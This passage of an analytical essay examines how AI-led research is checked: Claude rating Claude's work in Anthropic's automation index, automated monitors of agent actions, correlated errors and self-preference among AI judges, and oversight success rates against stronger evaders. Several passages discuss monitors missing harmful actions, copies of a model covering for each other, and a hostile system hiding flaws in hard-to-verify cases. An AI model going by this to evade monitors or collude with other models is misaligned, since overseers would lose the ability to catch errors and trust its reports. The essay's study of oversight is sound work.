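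Asking another model for an opinion takes much less work than formalising a proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts. Its reply described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. That opinion settles very little, because a correct formal proof of the result would override it and, without one, somebody would still have to find the error.

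### Claude as the rater of Claude's work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index has to rely on opinions of this kind because nobody has formally defined what it measures. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, a model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August 2026, 26 per cent of the measured work had reached AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

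*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model used the findings to assign the automation levels.

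Using a separate model prevents the investigator from grading its own report, but the two may still share a tendency to overrate what Claude does. The result is sensitive to this tendency because most of the work is just below the AL4 boundary. If the rater mistakenly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the index would be about 7 points too high. The rise since February is harder to explain this way. If the same rater had made this mistake in both months, the February figure would also have been well above 1 per cent, unless there was little AL3 work then.

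People could check a random sample of the ratings, which would reveal a consistent bias with fairly little effort. They would still disagree about borderline cases, since "most of the task" and "high-level prompt" have no exact meaning. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company also plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026), an outside proposal, recommends tracking both how much work AI does and whether oversight keeps pace with automation.

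Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

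A safety claim depends on how much the monitors miss, but these figures show only how much they catch. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitors rarely detect it. Staff could estimate how often the monitors miss harmful actions by planting some, though the estimate would apply only to the kinds of harm they thought of.

People read few transcripts because human attention is scarce. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The same shortage makes model-written reviews of safety documents attractive. When Claude Mythos Preview reviewed the alignment section for Opus 4.8, it had no formal definition of "aligned" to test the model against. More computing time would have let it read more documents but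 would not have supplied that definition.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A second model is useful as a checker to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose A and B each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and A approves B's answer whenever A would have given the same answer. The table compares independent errors with largely shared ones.

| | Independent errors | Largely shared errors |
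|---|---|---|
| B's answers that A approves | 68 | 92 |
| Wrong answers among those approved | 4 | 16 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 94% | 83% |

When A and B make errors independently, A catches 16 of B's 20 mistakes. When they tend to make the same errors, A catches only four, although neither model is less accurate. The second pair also agrees more often, so someone who looked only at agreement would probably trust it more.

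*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, measures this similarity. A simple version of their measure takes how often two models agree, subtracts the agreement one would expect from their accuracies alone, and divides by the largest possible value of that difference:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the models in the table, the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Independent errors give κ = 0, and the shared errors give (0.92 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.75. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and the probability it assigns to each option.

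Goel and colleagues then had models judge other models' answers. One judge, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, assessed about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models, which ranged from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. The researchers also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If a company uses two strong systems to check each other, improving both may therefore make each a less independent check on the other.

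A model from a different supplier may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

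Judges may also favour their own work directly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to compare news summaries. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy without special training. When the researchers trained other models to recognise their own writing better, those models' preference for it also grew. This suggests that removing the author's name is not enough to prevent this bias, since a model may recognise the style.

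These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the effect sizes may have changed since. They mostly concern ordinary errors and preferences. None tested whether two copies of a model would deliberately cover for each other, which would be a more serious problem for certification. A judge with ample time to find a mistake may still pass it because it has learned the same false belief as the model it is judging, so correlated error is neither a logical nor a computational limit. Running the judge again doesn't help, and adding similar judges helps much less than adding independent ones would.

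### When the system under review is stronger

A company may have to check each new model with an older one that it already trusts, so the two may not be equally capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat such a check as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. They rate general ability with Elo scores, as in chess, and estimate how skill in each game depends on that rating. A player rated 400 points above its opponent should win about ten out of eleven direct contests.

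They also model a chain in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This resembles what the company would do if A certified B and B went on to certify its own successor. At a total gap of 400 points, they estimate these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden opponents | 13.5% |
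| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Oversight becomes even less likely to succeed as the gap between overseer and evader grows. Debate's large advantage shows that the form of the check matters a good deal, but oversight still fails almost half the time in debate. The outcome also depends on more than general ability, because an overseer and an evader with the same general score may differ greatly in skill at a particular game.

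The percentages come from a model fitted to a few games, so they are not forecasts for real deployments. Success also depends on what the overseer is given to check. A Lean kernel has no general ability and would lose every one of these games, but, barring bugs, it can still reject an invalid proof from a vastly stronger system because checking a formal proof requires no judgment.

### Asking the people who know the subject

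Outsiders can provide a check that doesn't share a model's blind spots. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

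Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and people who have already worked on a question may be too attached to their own approach. The authors' judgement is still valuable evidence, because an experiment can be run competently without answering the research question. An automatic test can often establish that code runs, but judging whether the experiment supports the conclusion is closer to the contract example, where no formula defines a right answer.

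This kind of check is hard to do often, because few people know any given research question well and each review takes their time. It also becomes less conclusive as the work moves beyond what the experts understand. Mathematicians faced with hundreds of AI-written manuscripts may already be in this position, but they can ask for a Lean proof.

### Whether the formal limits will matter more

Better systems could make the formal limits matter more in practice by removing the obstacles that now come first. If models learn to formalise any argument with little effort, the claims that remain unverified will increasingly be those whose shortest proofs are very long or don't exist in the chosen theory. Greater autonomy may also make the limits matter more. People still supervise all the work that Claude leads, but an agent that developed and deployed its own successors without supervision, and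 acted only on proofs, would have to deal with the Löbian obstacle.

Worst cases for verification may also become common when the systems being verified are capable, because a system hiding a flaw can search for a case that is hard to verify, much as a prover can search for a bug in a proof checker. A company that expects this can't rely much on how easily its tools verify cooperative designs.

However, none of the failures in these examples came from a formal limit. A sign error invalidated three manuscripts, a Lean proof didn't match its paper, and the automation levels had no exact definition. More capable systems could fix the first two problems without running into incompleteness. They could also make verification easier, because a strong prover can do the difficult work of finding a proof while the checker stays small. Companies can choose designs and claims that suit such proofs instead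 of trying to verify everything a system might do.

Computational limits may also turn out to be weaker than theorists expected. On the same day as the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI released a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis states that the worst cases of 3-SAT, the logic puzzle that Katz and colleagues built into a neural network, take exponentially many steps to solve. If the disproof is correct, the number of steps can grow more slowly, but it could still grow faster than any polynomial, so the result would not show that P equals NP. A method that is faster in theory may also be useless in practice. Unlike the hypothesis, the halting theorem is proven, so no new algorithm could overturn it.

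Computational limits therefore seem more likely than logical ones to become more important, mainly because a hostile system can seek out hard instances. A company can avoid most of the logical limits by asking about one program or one claim, but it will first have to state the claim exactly. More capable models can help by proposing definitions of "safe" or "fair", though people will still have to decide whether a definition matches what they meant.
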